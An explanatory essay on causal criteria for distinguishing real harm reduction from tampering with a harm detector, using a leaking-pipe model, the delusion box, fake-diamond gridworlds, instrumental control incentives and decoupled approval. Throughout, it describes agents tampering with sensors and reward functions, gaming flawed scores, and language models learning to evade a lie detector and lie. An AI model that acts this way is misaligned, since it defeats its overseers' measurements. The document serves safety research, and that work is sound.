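# Causal criteria for telling harm reduction from tampering with a harm detector

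## The causal model: harm, detector, reading and penalty

Developers sometimes train an AI system with a penalty to make it do less of something, such as telling lies or writing insecure code. They usually cannot score the behavior directly, so they base the penalty on a detector's reading of it, and the system learns from that penalty.

The *harm* is the outcome in the world that the designers want to reduce, whether or not anything records it. The *detector* turns evidence about the harm into a number, called the *reading*. The detector can be a physical sensor, a classifier, a human rater, or a probe, which is a small model that takes a neural network's internal activations as input. The training process computes the *penalty* from the reading. The *policy* is the rule the system uses to choose its actions, and training changes the policy to reduce the penalty.

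A penalty can fall because there is less harm, or because the detector registers less of the same amount of harm. Both can produce the same number, so designers who see only the penalty cannot tell which happened. Causal criteria for tampering are attempts to state the difference precisely enough to check on an actual system.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained language models using a lie detector that the models could learn to evade. The models answer questions about a supplied context, and a lie is an answer that the context directly contradicts. Cundy and Gleave fit the detector to a model's internal activations on a small labelled sample. Answers that the detector flags go to an expensive reviewer, who marks lies down. The rest go to cheap reviewers, who prefer the lies. A truthful answer is worth 1, an undetected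 lie 2 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share p of the lies (its *sensitivity*, for a yes-or-no detector), a lie is worth 2(1 − p) − p, or 2 − 3p, on average. This is more than a truthful answer is worth whenever p is below one third, so a policy can score higher than an honest one by finding a kind of lie that the detector catches less than a third of the time. Some training runs produced honest policies, while others produced policies that evaded the detector and lied in more than 85% of their answers.

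To tell the two outcomes apart, we have to ask what the reading would have been under different conditions, for example if the model had told the truth, or if the detector had been as good at catching the new lies as the old ones. Causal models give such questions a definite meaning.

### Structural causal models and the do-operator

A structural causal model is a list of variables with an equation for each variable that has causes inside the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), the other controls are 0 or 1, and there are three equations:

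- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

If the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on the grill, then the gas level, the flame and the meat all take the value 3. For the meat, 3 means well done. Variables with an equation are *endogenous*. The others, here the four that the cook sets, are *exogenous*, meaning that their values come from outside the model.

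In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define a causal model in general as a set of exogenous variables, a set of endogenous variables, one function for each endogenous variable, and a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. All the randomness is in the exogenous variables. Once their values are fixed, the functions determine every other variable, provided that no variable causes itself through a chain of functions. Drawing an arrow into each variable from every variable in its function gives a causal graph. The graph contains less information than the functions do. For example, the grill's graph would look the same if the flame were the sum of gas level and igniter instead of their product.

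An intervention sets a variable by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves every other mechanism alone. Suppose somebody pours kerosene into the grill and lights it, so that the flame is low whatever the gas level. In the model, we replace the equation for Flame with Flame = 1. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because changes travel only in the direction of the arrows. We write this intervention as do(Flame = 1) and call the altered set of equations a *submodel*.

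The do-operator distinguishes setting a variable from observing it, because the two support different conclusions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Causal Reasoning* gives the example of a person who sees the lights on in a house and may infer that someone is home, an inference they can't make if they have just switched the lights on themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* uses a barometer, which is itself a detector. A drop in air pressure lowers the mercury and, a little later, brings a storm, so P(storm | mercury low) is high. But forcing the mercury down by hand doesn't cause a storm, and holding it up doesn't prevent one, so P(storm | do(mercury low)) is just the ordinary chance of a storm. A detector's readings may likewise have closely matched the harm in the past, but that record doesn't show what will happen to the harm once a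 training process starts acting on the reading.

A hard intervention fixes a variable at a constant, while a *soft* intervention replaces the variable's function with another function, as a clogged hose might halve the gas level at every setting of the knob. A stuck gauge is a hard intervention on a detector's reading, but a dirty lens is a soft one because the reading still changes with the harm, only by less.

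### Potential responses and nested counterfactuals

The *potential response* of a variable Y to do(X = x) is the value Y would take under that intervention. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, writes it $Y_x(u)$, where u is the unit or situation, meaning one particular setting of the exogenous variables. In the grill, the potential response of Meat cooked to do(Flame = 1) is 1. Because u is fixed, this describes the same dinner over a different flame. When u is uncertain, $Y_x$ is a random variable, and a randomised trial can estimate its distribution. Pearl borrowed the subscript from Rubin's potential-outcome framework in statistics. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, compare that framework with structural equations and causal graphs and show how to use them together.

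Some questions combine two situations. In Pearl's example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. We can ask how a patient would fare without the drug, but with as much aspirin as the drug would have led her to take. We cannot write this as an intervention with a fixed dose, because the dose is whatever she would have taken in a situation that did not arise. Instead, we have to set the aspirin to a potential response, which gives a *nested counterfactual*.

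Everitt and colleagues work through a nested counterfactual in *Agent Incentives*, for a system that picks posts to show a user. The post D affects the user's opinion O, and both affect the clicks U. They write $U_{O_d}$ for the clicks the default post would get if the user's opinion were what another post d would have made it. To compute this, they first apply do(D = d) to the model, with the exogenous variables held at their actual values, and find the resulting opinion o. They then return to the original model, with its default post, apply do(O = o), and take the value of the clicks. Post d therefore influences the clicks only through the opinion.

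With known equations that is mere arithmetic. Patients are harder. Pearl, following Robins and Greenland, points out that nobody can learn how much aspirin an untreated patient would take under treatment without treating her, and then she is no longer an untreated patient. *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (2021) contains a partial remedy, a proof that every nested counterfactual has an unnested equivalent. For the aspirin case, with x for the drug, x* for no drug and Z for the dose of aspirin, the equivalence is

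$$P(Y_{x^*, Z_x} = y) = \sum_z P(Y_{x^*, z} = y \text{ and } Z_x = z).$$

Each term on the right is the probability that the patient would take dose z if treated, and would also reach outcome y if untreated and given dose z. The counterfactuals are no longer nested. But *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming* (2026) makes explicit that the two events belong to different submodels that share one set of exogenous variables, so we still need to know something about the same patient in two situations at once.

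### Causal influence diagrams

Causal influence diagrams add a decision-maker, which the grill example lacks. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates them with a program that recommends a calorie intake. The recommendation is a *decision node*, and the user's fitness, which the program is to maximise, is a *utility node*. Everything else is a *chance node*, in this case the user's physical activity and the step count from a fitness tracker. Arrows run from activity to both step count and fitness, and from the recommendation to fitness.

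Another arrow, from the step count to the recommendation, is an *information link*, which marks what information is available at the moment of decision. No such link comes from physical activity, so the program has to use the step count as a proxy. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, draw decisions as squares, utilities as diamonds, chance nodes as circles and information links as dotted arrows.

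A structural causal influence model is a diagram with functions attached. *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, defines it so that every node has a function except the decision. Supplying a policy for the decision gives an ordinary structural causal model, in which interventions and potential responses work as before. This is a convenient way to represent a training run, because training supplies the policy, and changing the policy leaves the other functions unchanged.

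If a causal diagram has no directed path from X to Y, then X cannot affect Y under any functions that fit the diagram. If there is a path, X may affect Y, but a function along the path may ignore its input. For this reason, Everitt and colleagues, in the reward-tampering paper, use diagrams only to rule out instrumental goals, which are things an agent would bring about as a means to reward. Researchers are still extending the framework. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) traces it from Koller and Milch's influence diagrams for several agents to the more recent structural causal games, and builds on both.

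### A leaking pipe with a sensor

A controller runs a small plant with two pipes, A and B. Either can leak, and the harm H is the total leak in litres over one day. Pipe A has a sensor and pipe B has none. The sensor's reading M is s times the leak from pipe A, where s is the sensor's sensitivity, and the controller's penalty equals M. With A and B standing for the leaks as well as the pipes, the equations are

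- H = A + B
- M = s × A

At baseline, pipe A leaks 10 litres, pipe B leaks nothing and s is 1, so the harm and the reading are both 10. The controller can choose one of four policies. *Repair* mends most of the hole in pipe A. *Cover* leaves the hole alone and covers the sensor, which then registers a fifth of the leak. *Mixed* halves the leak and partly covers the sensor. *Reroute* diverts 8 of the 10 litres into pipe B, where they still escape.

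| Policy | Leak from A | Leak from B | Harm H | Sensitivity s | Reading M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Repair | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Cover | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Mixed | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Reroute | 2 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 2 |

The penalty drops by 80% under all four policies. The harm drops by 80% under Repair and by half under Mixed, and does not drop under Cover or Reroute. An inspector who has only the reading cannot tell the four policies apart. If she also measures the leak from pipe A, she can identify Cover and Mixed. Repair and Reroute still look alike because they agree on A, s and M, so she would have to check pipe B to tell them apart.

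The plant's causal influence diagram has one square, for the controller's action. Solid arrows run from the square to three circles, for the leak from A, the leak from B and the sensitivity s. Both leaks have arrows into a circle for H. The leak from A and the sensitivity have arrows into a circle for M, and M has an arrow into a diamond, whose value is −M because the controller maximises utility and M is a penalty. If the controller can consult yesterday's reading, the diagram has another circle for that reading, with a dotted arrow into the square. Today's reading cannot have an arrow into the square because it comes after the action, and the arrow would close a loop.

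Two paths lead from the action to the reading, the *harm path* through the leak from A and the *detector path* through s. No arrow leaves H, and none leads from B to M. The leak from pipe B therefore cannot affect the penalty for any choice of numbers, and Reroute scores exactly as well as Repair.

The do-operator defines s as the amount the reading rises when we set the leak from pipe A one litre higher and leave everything else alone. That rise is 1 litre under Repair or Reroute, 0.4 under Mixed and 0.2 under Cover. Setting the leak from pipe B one litre higher doesn't change the reading under any policy. The sensor's sensitivity to the harm therefore depends on which pipe the extra litre comes from, and s measures it for pipe A only.

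Nested counterfactuals can describe states that none of the policies produces. One example is the reading if pipe A leaked as it does at baseline but the sensor were only as sensitive as it is under Mixed. Under Mixed, s is 0.4. Setting s to 0.4 in the baseline gives a reading of 0.4 × 10 = 4.

Real leak monitoring fails in similar ways. *Leak Detection and Repair* (US Environmental Protection Agency, 2014) reports that plants widely fail to comply with the agency's rules on testing valves and other equipment for leaks. In 1999 the EPA estimated that this non-compliance was letting an extra 40,000 tons of volatile organic compounds escape each year from valves at petroleum refineries alone. One common problem is that plants do not identify all the components that the rules cover, and a valve missing from the register is in the same position as pipe B. The estimate covers carelessness as well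 as any deliberate evasion, and the plant's equations likewise describe what the controller does without representing its motive.

There are four main views on where harm reduction ends and tampering begins. In the reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues say that an agent tampers when it pushes the relation between the harm and the reading outside the range that the designers intended. The second view defines tampering by incentive or intention. There is an instrumental control incentive if an optimal agent's expected utility depends on its influence over the detector, and there is intention if the policy actually aims at that influence. The third view uses what Pearl calls path-specific effects to divide the fall in the reading between the harm path and the detector path. On the fourth, the tracking view, how the reading fell does not matter as long as it still rises and falls with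 the harm.

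## Tampering as a change in how the detector responds to harm

In the reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues identify tampering by asking whether the detector's reading would follow a rise or fall in harm as the designers intended. An agent has tampered if it has changed whether the reading would do so, whatever its reasons and however little its penalty fell. This view goes back to a thought experiment about an agent that can feed itself false observations.

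### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, describe an environment with two parts: an inner environment that produces observations, and a "delusion box" that applies a function d to each observation before it reaches the agent. At first d leaves observations unchanged, but each of the agent's actions includes a new program for the box, so the agent can replace d with any function it chooses.

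One of the agents they consider is a reinforcement-learning agent, which chooses its actions to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of the observation, so the agent can program the box to replace it with 1 at every step. It will do this if it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is then worth more than P, while leaving it alone is worth less than Pr̄ + (1 − P), because no reward exceeds 1. The agent therefore uses the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.5, this threshold is two thirds.

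Ring and Orseau argue that agents with a fixed goal and agents that try to predict their own inputs would also use the box. Only an agent that seeks knowledge of its environment has a reason to avoid the box.

Tampering is easy to recognise here because d starts out as the identity function, and any other function distorts the observation. Real detectors have no such baseline. For example, turning a camera changes its picture, but we wouldn't usually call that tampering. Everitt and colleagues therefore allow some variation in how observations relate to the world, and count a change as tampering only if it goes too far.

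### An observation function that the agent can change

The starting point is the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. At each time step the agent takes an action, and the action and the current state of the world together determine the probabilities of the next state. A reward function assigns a reward to each state. In a *partially observed* process, the reward function computes the reward from an observation, such as a camera image, rather than from the state itself.

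Everitt and colleagues add a parameter for how the observation depends on the state:

$$O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t)$$

Here $S_t$ is the state at time t, $O_t$ is the observation and $\Theta^O_t$ is the observation parameter. The parameter determines what observation a given state produces, much as a camera's settings determine the image of a scene. Its next value depends on its current value, the state and the agent's action. The agent can therefore raise its reward by changing the state, as the designers want, or by changing the parameter, which changes the input to the reward function.

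A reward function works only if its input is related to the *task-relevant features* of the state, the things the task is about. The designers assume such a relation and accept that it will vary somewhat. For example, if the agent and the reward function share a camera, the relation changes every time the agent turns its head. The agent tampers with the input if it changes the relation "beyond its intended range of variation". In the model, this means influencing the observation parameter to take a value outside an intended range. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination, and stops driving.

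In a footnote, Everitt and colleagues define the relation, "somewhat loosely" in their words, by the effect that an intervention on a task-relevant feature would have on the reward function's input a little later. In the car example, we could tow the car a kilometre down the road. The position reported by a working receiver would shift by a kilometre, but if the car has exploited the bug, the reported position would stay at the destination. This definition gives the view much of its strength because it replaces a vague word with something an experimenter could measure without knowing how the car makes its decisions.

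### Fake diamonds in a gridworld

The paper's worked example is a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and its task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. The agent and the reward function both see only four tiles, up and to the right of the agent. The reward depends on the number of diamonds in the latest observation of the goal area. To solve the task without tampering, the agent steps up once, then right once, which pushes a diamond into the goal area, and then stops.

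Two special tiles change what the agent and the reward function observe. Each visit to one adds a fake diamond to a tile in view, and each visit to the other adds a fake rock. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to pictures that the agent tapes to its camera lens. The fakes move with the agent, and trying to add a fifth removes them all. To get the most reward, the agent visits the diamond tile until fake diamonds fill its view, then walks to the goal area. The reward function counts a diamond on every goal tile in view, although the agent has not delivered any.

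We can apply the footnote's intervention here by putting a real diamond on an empty goal tile that is in view. The count rises by one if the lens is clear, but doesn't change if a fake diamond already covers that tile. After one fake, the reward function no longer responds to one of the four tiles. After four, nothing that happens to the real diamonds affects its input.

A fake rock also takes the observation function out of its intended range, though it brings the agent no reward. An agent that wandered onto the rock tile by accident would have tampered too. This differs from everyday usage, in which tampering suggests a purpose, but it lets an experimenter identify tampering without having to work out the agent's goals.

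### Why the whole state is the wrong comparison

Everitt and colleagues define tampering as a change in how the observation depends on the task-relevant features, because a definition based on the whole state of the world would miss some cases. If an agent holds up a picture of a diamond to a camera, the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. The image depends on the whole state exactly as before, and only its dependence on the real diamonds has changed.

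The leaking pipe has the same problem. Let W be the water that reaches the sensor's surface. The reading equals W with or without a cover, so a definition based on the full state, which includes W, would not count the Cover policy as tampering, even though the cover reduces the reading from the full amount of the leak to a fifth of it. To detect the tampering, the modeller has to treat the leak as the feature and include the cover in the sensitivity s. The plant's equations do this, but someone who treated W as the feature could write equally correct equations and find no tampering.

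### Gaming, and changes to the reward function itself

An agent can also exploit a flaw that was there from the start. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that circled a small lagoon, hitting the same targets for a high score while losing every race. This is gaming, because the agent left the scoring unchanged. The paper models gaming and tampering in the same way, with a single corruption function that turns the true reward in each state into the observed one. The function covers both the boat and a house robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower. It represents how wrong the reward is in each state, but not whether the agent introduced the error or found it.

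*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes gaming from tampering using two assumptions that standard reinforcement learning makes about feedback. Feedback is *accurate* if what the designers supply represents what they want, and *secure* if the agent cannot influence it. Gaming exploits inaccurate feedback, and tampering exploits insecure feedback. In the reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues use "gaming" more broadly and count input tampering as one kind of it, but they agree that an agent has not tampered if it merely visits states that the reward function overvalues. For example, suppose the plant's sensor had never worked between midnight and four, and the controller let pipe A leak only during those hours. The reading would fall to zero, but the sensor's response to a leak at any given hour would not have changed.

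An agent can also tamper with the reward function itself. In a second version of the gridworld, one tile holds the reward for each rock and another holds the reward for each diamond. When the agent stands on a tile, its value switches between −1 and +1. The designers want only diamonds, but an optimal agent sets both values to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter report experiments in a similar grid, where the agent changes the rules by pushing words around. A standard agent quickly learned to do this. It collected more reward than an agent they had designed not to tamper, but was much worse at collecting diamonds.

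For the plant, the equivalent would be a controller that leaves the sensor alone and edits the program that turns the reading into a penalty. *Reward Tampering Problems* treats tampering with the reward function separately from tampering with its input, because designers can test an implemented reward function by feeding it any string of bits and looking at the output. The function from diamonds to camera images is much harder to query because it takes the world as its input. Everitt and colleagues therefore propose different remedies, and for input tampering they suggest rewards based on the agent's whole history or on its beliefs. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) keeps the same division, with gaming as a further category. The distinction matters less if we only want to know whether a low penalty is genuine. Kumar and colleagues argue that changing the function that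 computes the feedback is equivalent to corrupting its output at every step, provided that the agent observes the same feedback either way.

### The intervention test on the pipe

The definition also applies to a penalty if we reverse the sign. The agent then gains by hiding evidence of failure rather than by producing false evidence of success. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which is about how neural networks might learn and preserve care, counts both falsified reports and hidden observations as input tampering.

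In the plant, the leak from pipe A is the task-relevant feature, the reading M is the input from which the penalty is computed, and the sensitivity s is the observation parameter. Suppose the designers intended s to stay between 0.9 and 1.1, to allow for a little wear. A controller tampers if it moves s out of that range. To check, we let its policy run, set the leak from A to 10 litres and read M. Since M = s × A, dividing the reading by 10 gives s.

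| Policy | Leak from A, left alone | Reading, left alone | Reading with the leak set to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Repair | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Cover | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Mixed | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Reroute | 2 | 2 | 10 |

An untampered sensor should now read between 9 and 11. Repair passes, so its ordinary reading of 2 reflects a small leak. Cover and Mixed fail. Mixed fails even though it halved the leak, because the test measures the state of the sensor, not how much harm the controller prevented. Reroute passes because it leaves the sensor as it was and exploits the fact that pipe B has no sensor. On this view Reroute is gaming rather than tampering, though whether it should count as tampering depends on what we take the harm and the detector to be.

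The test fixes the policy and the leak in the same situation, so it needs no nested counterfactual, and an inspector could carry it out by reopening the hole and collecting the water. As with the barometer, she has to set the leak herself rather than wait for a day when it is large, because days with a large leak might be cold days on which the sensor works badly for unrelated reasons. Under Repair, there are also no days with a 10-litre leak to observe.

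A single reading at 10 litres is enough only because this sensor multiplies the leak by a constant. Suppose the controller instead winds the meter back by 8 litres every day, so that M = A − 8 for leaks of at least 8 litres. Each extra litre in that range still adds a litre to the reading, so the sensitivity looks perfect, but the meter reads 2 when the leak is set to 10. Other interference might leave the reading correct at 10 litres and wrong at 3. A careful inspector would therefore test several leak sizes and compare the whole curve of readings with the one the designers intended.

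Kumar and colleagues built a simulated world in which an agent can produce an offset like this by moving blocks. The simulation stores the reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or carry like any other object, and moving the base block adds a constant error to every later reward. The intended task is to collect apples. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent ignored the apples and went straight to the blocks to carry them around. Another agent, which tried to maximise a score for each action separately, gathered apples as intended until it came close enough to a block that moving it would bring an immediate gain. To measure the damage, the researchers compare the value that the simulation writes to the blocks with the value that the agent later reads from them. This is close to the inspector's test, in which somebody also checks the output against a known input.

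### Who sets the intended range

The designers have to choose the range from 0.9 to 1.1, since the plant's equations don't determine it, and they also have to decide that the leak is the feature that matters. Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, raises this kind of objection to the whole idea of "wireheading", an older and looser name for an agent's seizing its own reward signal. In his example, an AI gets its reward when a certain person presses a button, and it tricks the person into pressing it. If the person is a tester who should press only when the AI behaves well, this is clearly wireheading. But if he is a meddlesome government inspector, and the developers want him to press the button so that he will go away, the trick does what they want. The software and the behaviour are the same in both cases, so Armstrong concludes that wireheading exists only relative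 to a goal that somebody has in mind.

The definition based on intended range can accommodate both cases. With the tester, the task-relevant feature is the AI's good behaviour, and the trick changes how the button responds to it. With the unwelcome inspector, the feature is the button press itself, and the reward still tracks it accurately. The example nonetheless confirms that two people could agree on every arrow and number in a causal diagram and still disagree about whether the agent tampered.

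Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of tampering with the reward function depends on the conditions the designers intended and on reading some part of the environment as a reward function, so a standard Markov decision process doesn't contain enough information to identify tampering. The tiles that hold the reward values are ordinary tiles until someone specifies what they represent. They make this point about the reward function, but it applies equally to the tiles that add fake diamonds.

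A theorem in the 2017 paper on corrupted rewards supports them. For any world with true rewards between 0 and 1 and some pattern of corruption, there is a mirror world in which a state worth r is worth 1 − r instead, and where the corruption first turns 1 − r back into r and then distorts it as before. An agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, but whatever earns a lot of true reward in one earns little in the other. Everitt and colleagues derive from this that, if rewards can be corrupted in any way whatsoever, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy, where regret is the true reward a policy misses compared with the best one. The robot that gets full reward in the shower has no more reason to suspect that reward than the one it gets for baking cakes. Their positive results all rely on outside information, namely that certain states, such as those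 in which the agent is back in the lab, are free of corruption, and that only a limited number of others are corrupt.

I think the objection is right that the test requires a judgement, but this isn't very damaging. Makers of measuring instruments routinely state tolerances. If the plant's designers write theirs down before the controller starts work, anybody who runs the test afterwards should reach the same verdict. The choice of range can still change that verdict. With a range of 0.9 to 1.1, Mixed is tampering. If the designers expect sensors to get dirty and tolerate anything above 0.3, Mixed isn't tampering, though Cover still is. Sometimes the detector's purpose suggests where to put the limit. In Cundy and Gleave's set-up, an honest answer is worth more than a lie as long as the detector catches more than a third of lies, so the designers have a good reason not to accept a lower share.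 A range is harder to state for changes that nobody has thought of yet.

A better choice of range would not resolve the problem of neglect. Suppose that silt builds up on the plant's sensor and lowers s to 0.2 unless the controller flushes it. A controller that never flushes the sensor ends up with the same s as one that covers it. Whether the neglectful controller influenced the sensitivity depends on the comparison, since it did relative to a controller that flushes every morning but not relative to one that does nothing. Kumar and colleagues say that they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to preserve the conditions that a feedback mechanism needs. Corruption can also come from random exploration, or from the environment without the agent's help. They recommend measuring both the corruption and the agent's performance on the real task, and comparing them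 with those of a baseline agent. With the leak set to 10, the silted sensor and the covered one both read 2, so treating the two controllers differently requires information about the controllers as well as the sensor.

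## Judging by what the objective rewards or the policy intends

To tell the neglectful controller from the one that covers its sensor, we can ask whether the training objective rewarded influencing the sensor and whether the policy acted in order to influence it. The answers can differ because an objective may reward something the policy never learned to do, and a policy may reduce the sensor's sensitivity for reasons unrelated to the penalty.

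### Instrumental control incentives

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define what it means for an objective to reward control of a variable X. Let D be the agent's decision, pa^D the information it has when it decides, and 𝒰 its total utility. The nested counterfactual $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is the utility the agent would get if it followed its policy in every respect except that X took the value that another decision d would have given it. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on X if, for every optimal policy π*,

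$$E_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid pa^D] \neq E_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U} \mid pa^D].$$

In other words, if the agent could use d to change X and nothing else, its expected utility would change. The calculations below allow a different d for each optimal policy. In Pearl's terms, this is an indirect effect of the decision on utility through X. Indirect effects can also be used to measure how much of a fall in the reading came through the harm path and how much through the detector path.

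In the plant, Repair, Cover, Mixed and Reroute all give a reading of 2 and a utility of −2, so all four are optimal. Under Repair, pipe A leaks 2 litres and the sensitivity s is 1. If we change s to 0.2, its value under Cover, and leave the leak alone, the reading drops to 0.4. The same change also lowers the reading under Reroute. Under Cover and Mixed, restoring s to 1 raises the reading to 10 and 5 respectively. Changing the sensitivity therefore changes the reading under every optimal policy, so there is an incentive to control it. Similar calculations show an incentive to control the leak from pipe A. Under Cover, for example, reducing that leak to 2 litres lowers the reading to 0.4.

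The controller has no incentive to change the leak from pipe B or the harm H, because neither affects the reading. The objective gives it a reason to reduce one part of the harm, but no reason to reduce the total, which is what the designers care about.

Repair and Cover are equally optimal, and the incentive on the sensor is present under both. An incentive is a property of the objective and the environment, so an inspector can't use it to determine which controller tampered. It is more useful to designers before training, as a warning that their penalty makes tampering worthwhile.

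### What a diagram can rule out

Designers often don't know the equations at that stage, but they may know which variables affect which. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. A diagram admits an incentive if some choice of functions compatible with it would produce that incentive.

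One half of the proof shows that without a path from the decision to X, or from X to utility, the decision cannot affect utility through X, so $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ equals $\mathcal{U}$. The other half shows how to construct functions that produce an incentive for any diagram with a path from the decision through X to utility. The functions in a real system may be different, so a path never proves that an incentive exists.

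Suppose the plant's controller can also *seal* pipe A completely at no extra cost. The leak from A and the reading are then both zero, and sealing is the only optimal policy. With no leak to measure, the sensor's sensitivity doesn't affect the reading, so the incentive on the sensor disappears even though the diagram is unchanged.

Suppose there is also a blackout cover that disables the sensor by reducing s to zero. The reading is then zero even though 10 litres escape, so covering the sensor and sealing the pipe are both optimal policies. Under the definition, there is still no incentive on s, because s must matter under every optimal policy and it doesn't matter when the pipe is sealed. Calculating that there is no incentive is therefore weak reassurance, and a missing path is much stronger because it rules out any gain through the sensor.

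The criterion also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. It gives the same result for a cover that lowers the reading by 8 litres as for one that lowers it by a hundredth of a litre.

### Designs meant to remove the incentive

The most direct remedy is to change the objective so that no path to utility runs through the sensitive variable. Everitt and colleagues suggest this for a system that recommends posts and could get more clicks by changing the user's opinions. The designers would reward the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences instead of actual clicks, so the system would gain no reward from changing the user's opinions.

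Everitt and colleagues consider two other designs to address tampering with the input to a reward function. In the first, the reward depends on the whole history of the agent's actions and observations. That history shows whether the agent has followed a particular deterministic policy so far, so the function can give reward only while the agent follows it. They conclude that if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, some history-based reward function avoids the problem. In the gridworld with fake diamonds, it would reward only an agent that takes the two steps that deliver a real diamond and then stops.

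This establishes very little about practice. Designers who knew the right policy in such detail could install it directly. They would rather have a reward function that rewards a finished task and leaves the agent to work out how to finish it. Such a function is difficult to design when the agent can influence the evidence that the task is finished. History-based rewards also offer no protection against an agent that replaces the reward function, because the original function can no longer penalise it.

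The other design, which Hibbard proposed, computes the reward from the agent's *belief state*. An agent that plans with a predictive model keeps this summary of its history and uses it to predict future observations. A controller that has covered the sensor should still believe that pipe A is leaking 10 litres, so it would gain nothing from the cover.

One difficulty is that the way a model encodes its beliefs can change. A model might represent 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour. Everitt and colleagues argue that an agent that plans for such changes may have an instrumental goal to preserve its current model. An agent that plans as though its current model will choose all its future actions has no instrumental goal to influence later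 models. Both results assume that the reward function is fixed and that the model is *private*, meaning that neither it nor its belief states directly affect the outside world.

Even then, the reward function has to interpret the beliefs correctly, or the agent can game it by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. The beliefs also have to contain the relevant information. Training a model to predict observations rewards tracking the leak only if some future observation might reveal it. The gridworld meets this condition because the agent can clear the fakes from its view. The plant wouldn't meet it if the cover were permanent and nobody ever collected the water.

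A penalty based on a probe resembles a belief-based reward because both depend on the system's internal state. But training on the penalty changes the network that produces that state, so the encoding may change too.

### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) lets the agent tamper with its feedback but changes how the agent learns from that feedback. A supervisor scores how good an action would be overall, including its long-term effects, so the agent needs to maximise only its next score. In ordinary training, the agent learns from the score for the action it takes, so an action that corrupts the scoring can raise its own score. With decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It takes one, asks the supervisor to score the other, and learns only from that score.

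Suppose a supervisor at the plant scores each action by the litres of harm it prevents, giving Repair 8 points and Cover none, but taking Cover adds 20 points to every score that day. In ordinary training, Cover gets 20 points and Repair gets 8, so the controller learns to cover the sensor. With decoupling, if the controller takes Cover with probability p, the average score is 8 + 20p for questions about Repair and 20p for questions about Cover, so Repair stays 8 points ahead whatever p is.

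The same thing happens in a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy's parameters θ to make high-scoring actions more likely. Let k be the action in the question, δ(s, k) its true score in state s, and c the corruption caused by the action actually taken. The expected update is proportional to

$$E[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] = E[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] + E[c]\,E[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)].$$

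We can separate c this way because the agent draws the two actions independently. The last factor is always zero, so the corruption has no effect on average.

The result requires the corruption to add the same amount to every score, whichever action the question is about. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for a "self-aggrandizing" action, which raises the score only for questions about itself. If covering the sensor adds 20 points only to scores for Cover, the averages are 8 for Repair and 20p for Cover, so Cover has the higher average when p exceeds 0.4. When p is below 0.4, the controller still learns to repair. This fits their suspicion that decoupling may work without the strict assumption if the agent rarely chooses such actions.

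They tested the method in Kumar and colleagues' simulated world, where the agent can push the blocks that store its feedback. The task was to gather small apples and then unlock a door to a large one. They classed an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
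| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| True rewards, with no blocks in between | 6% | 14.8 |

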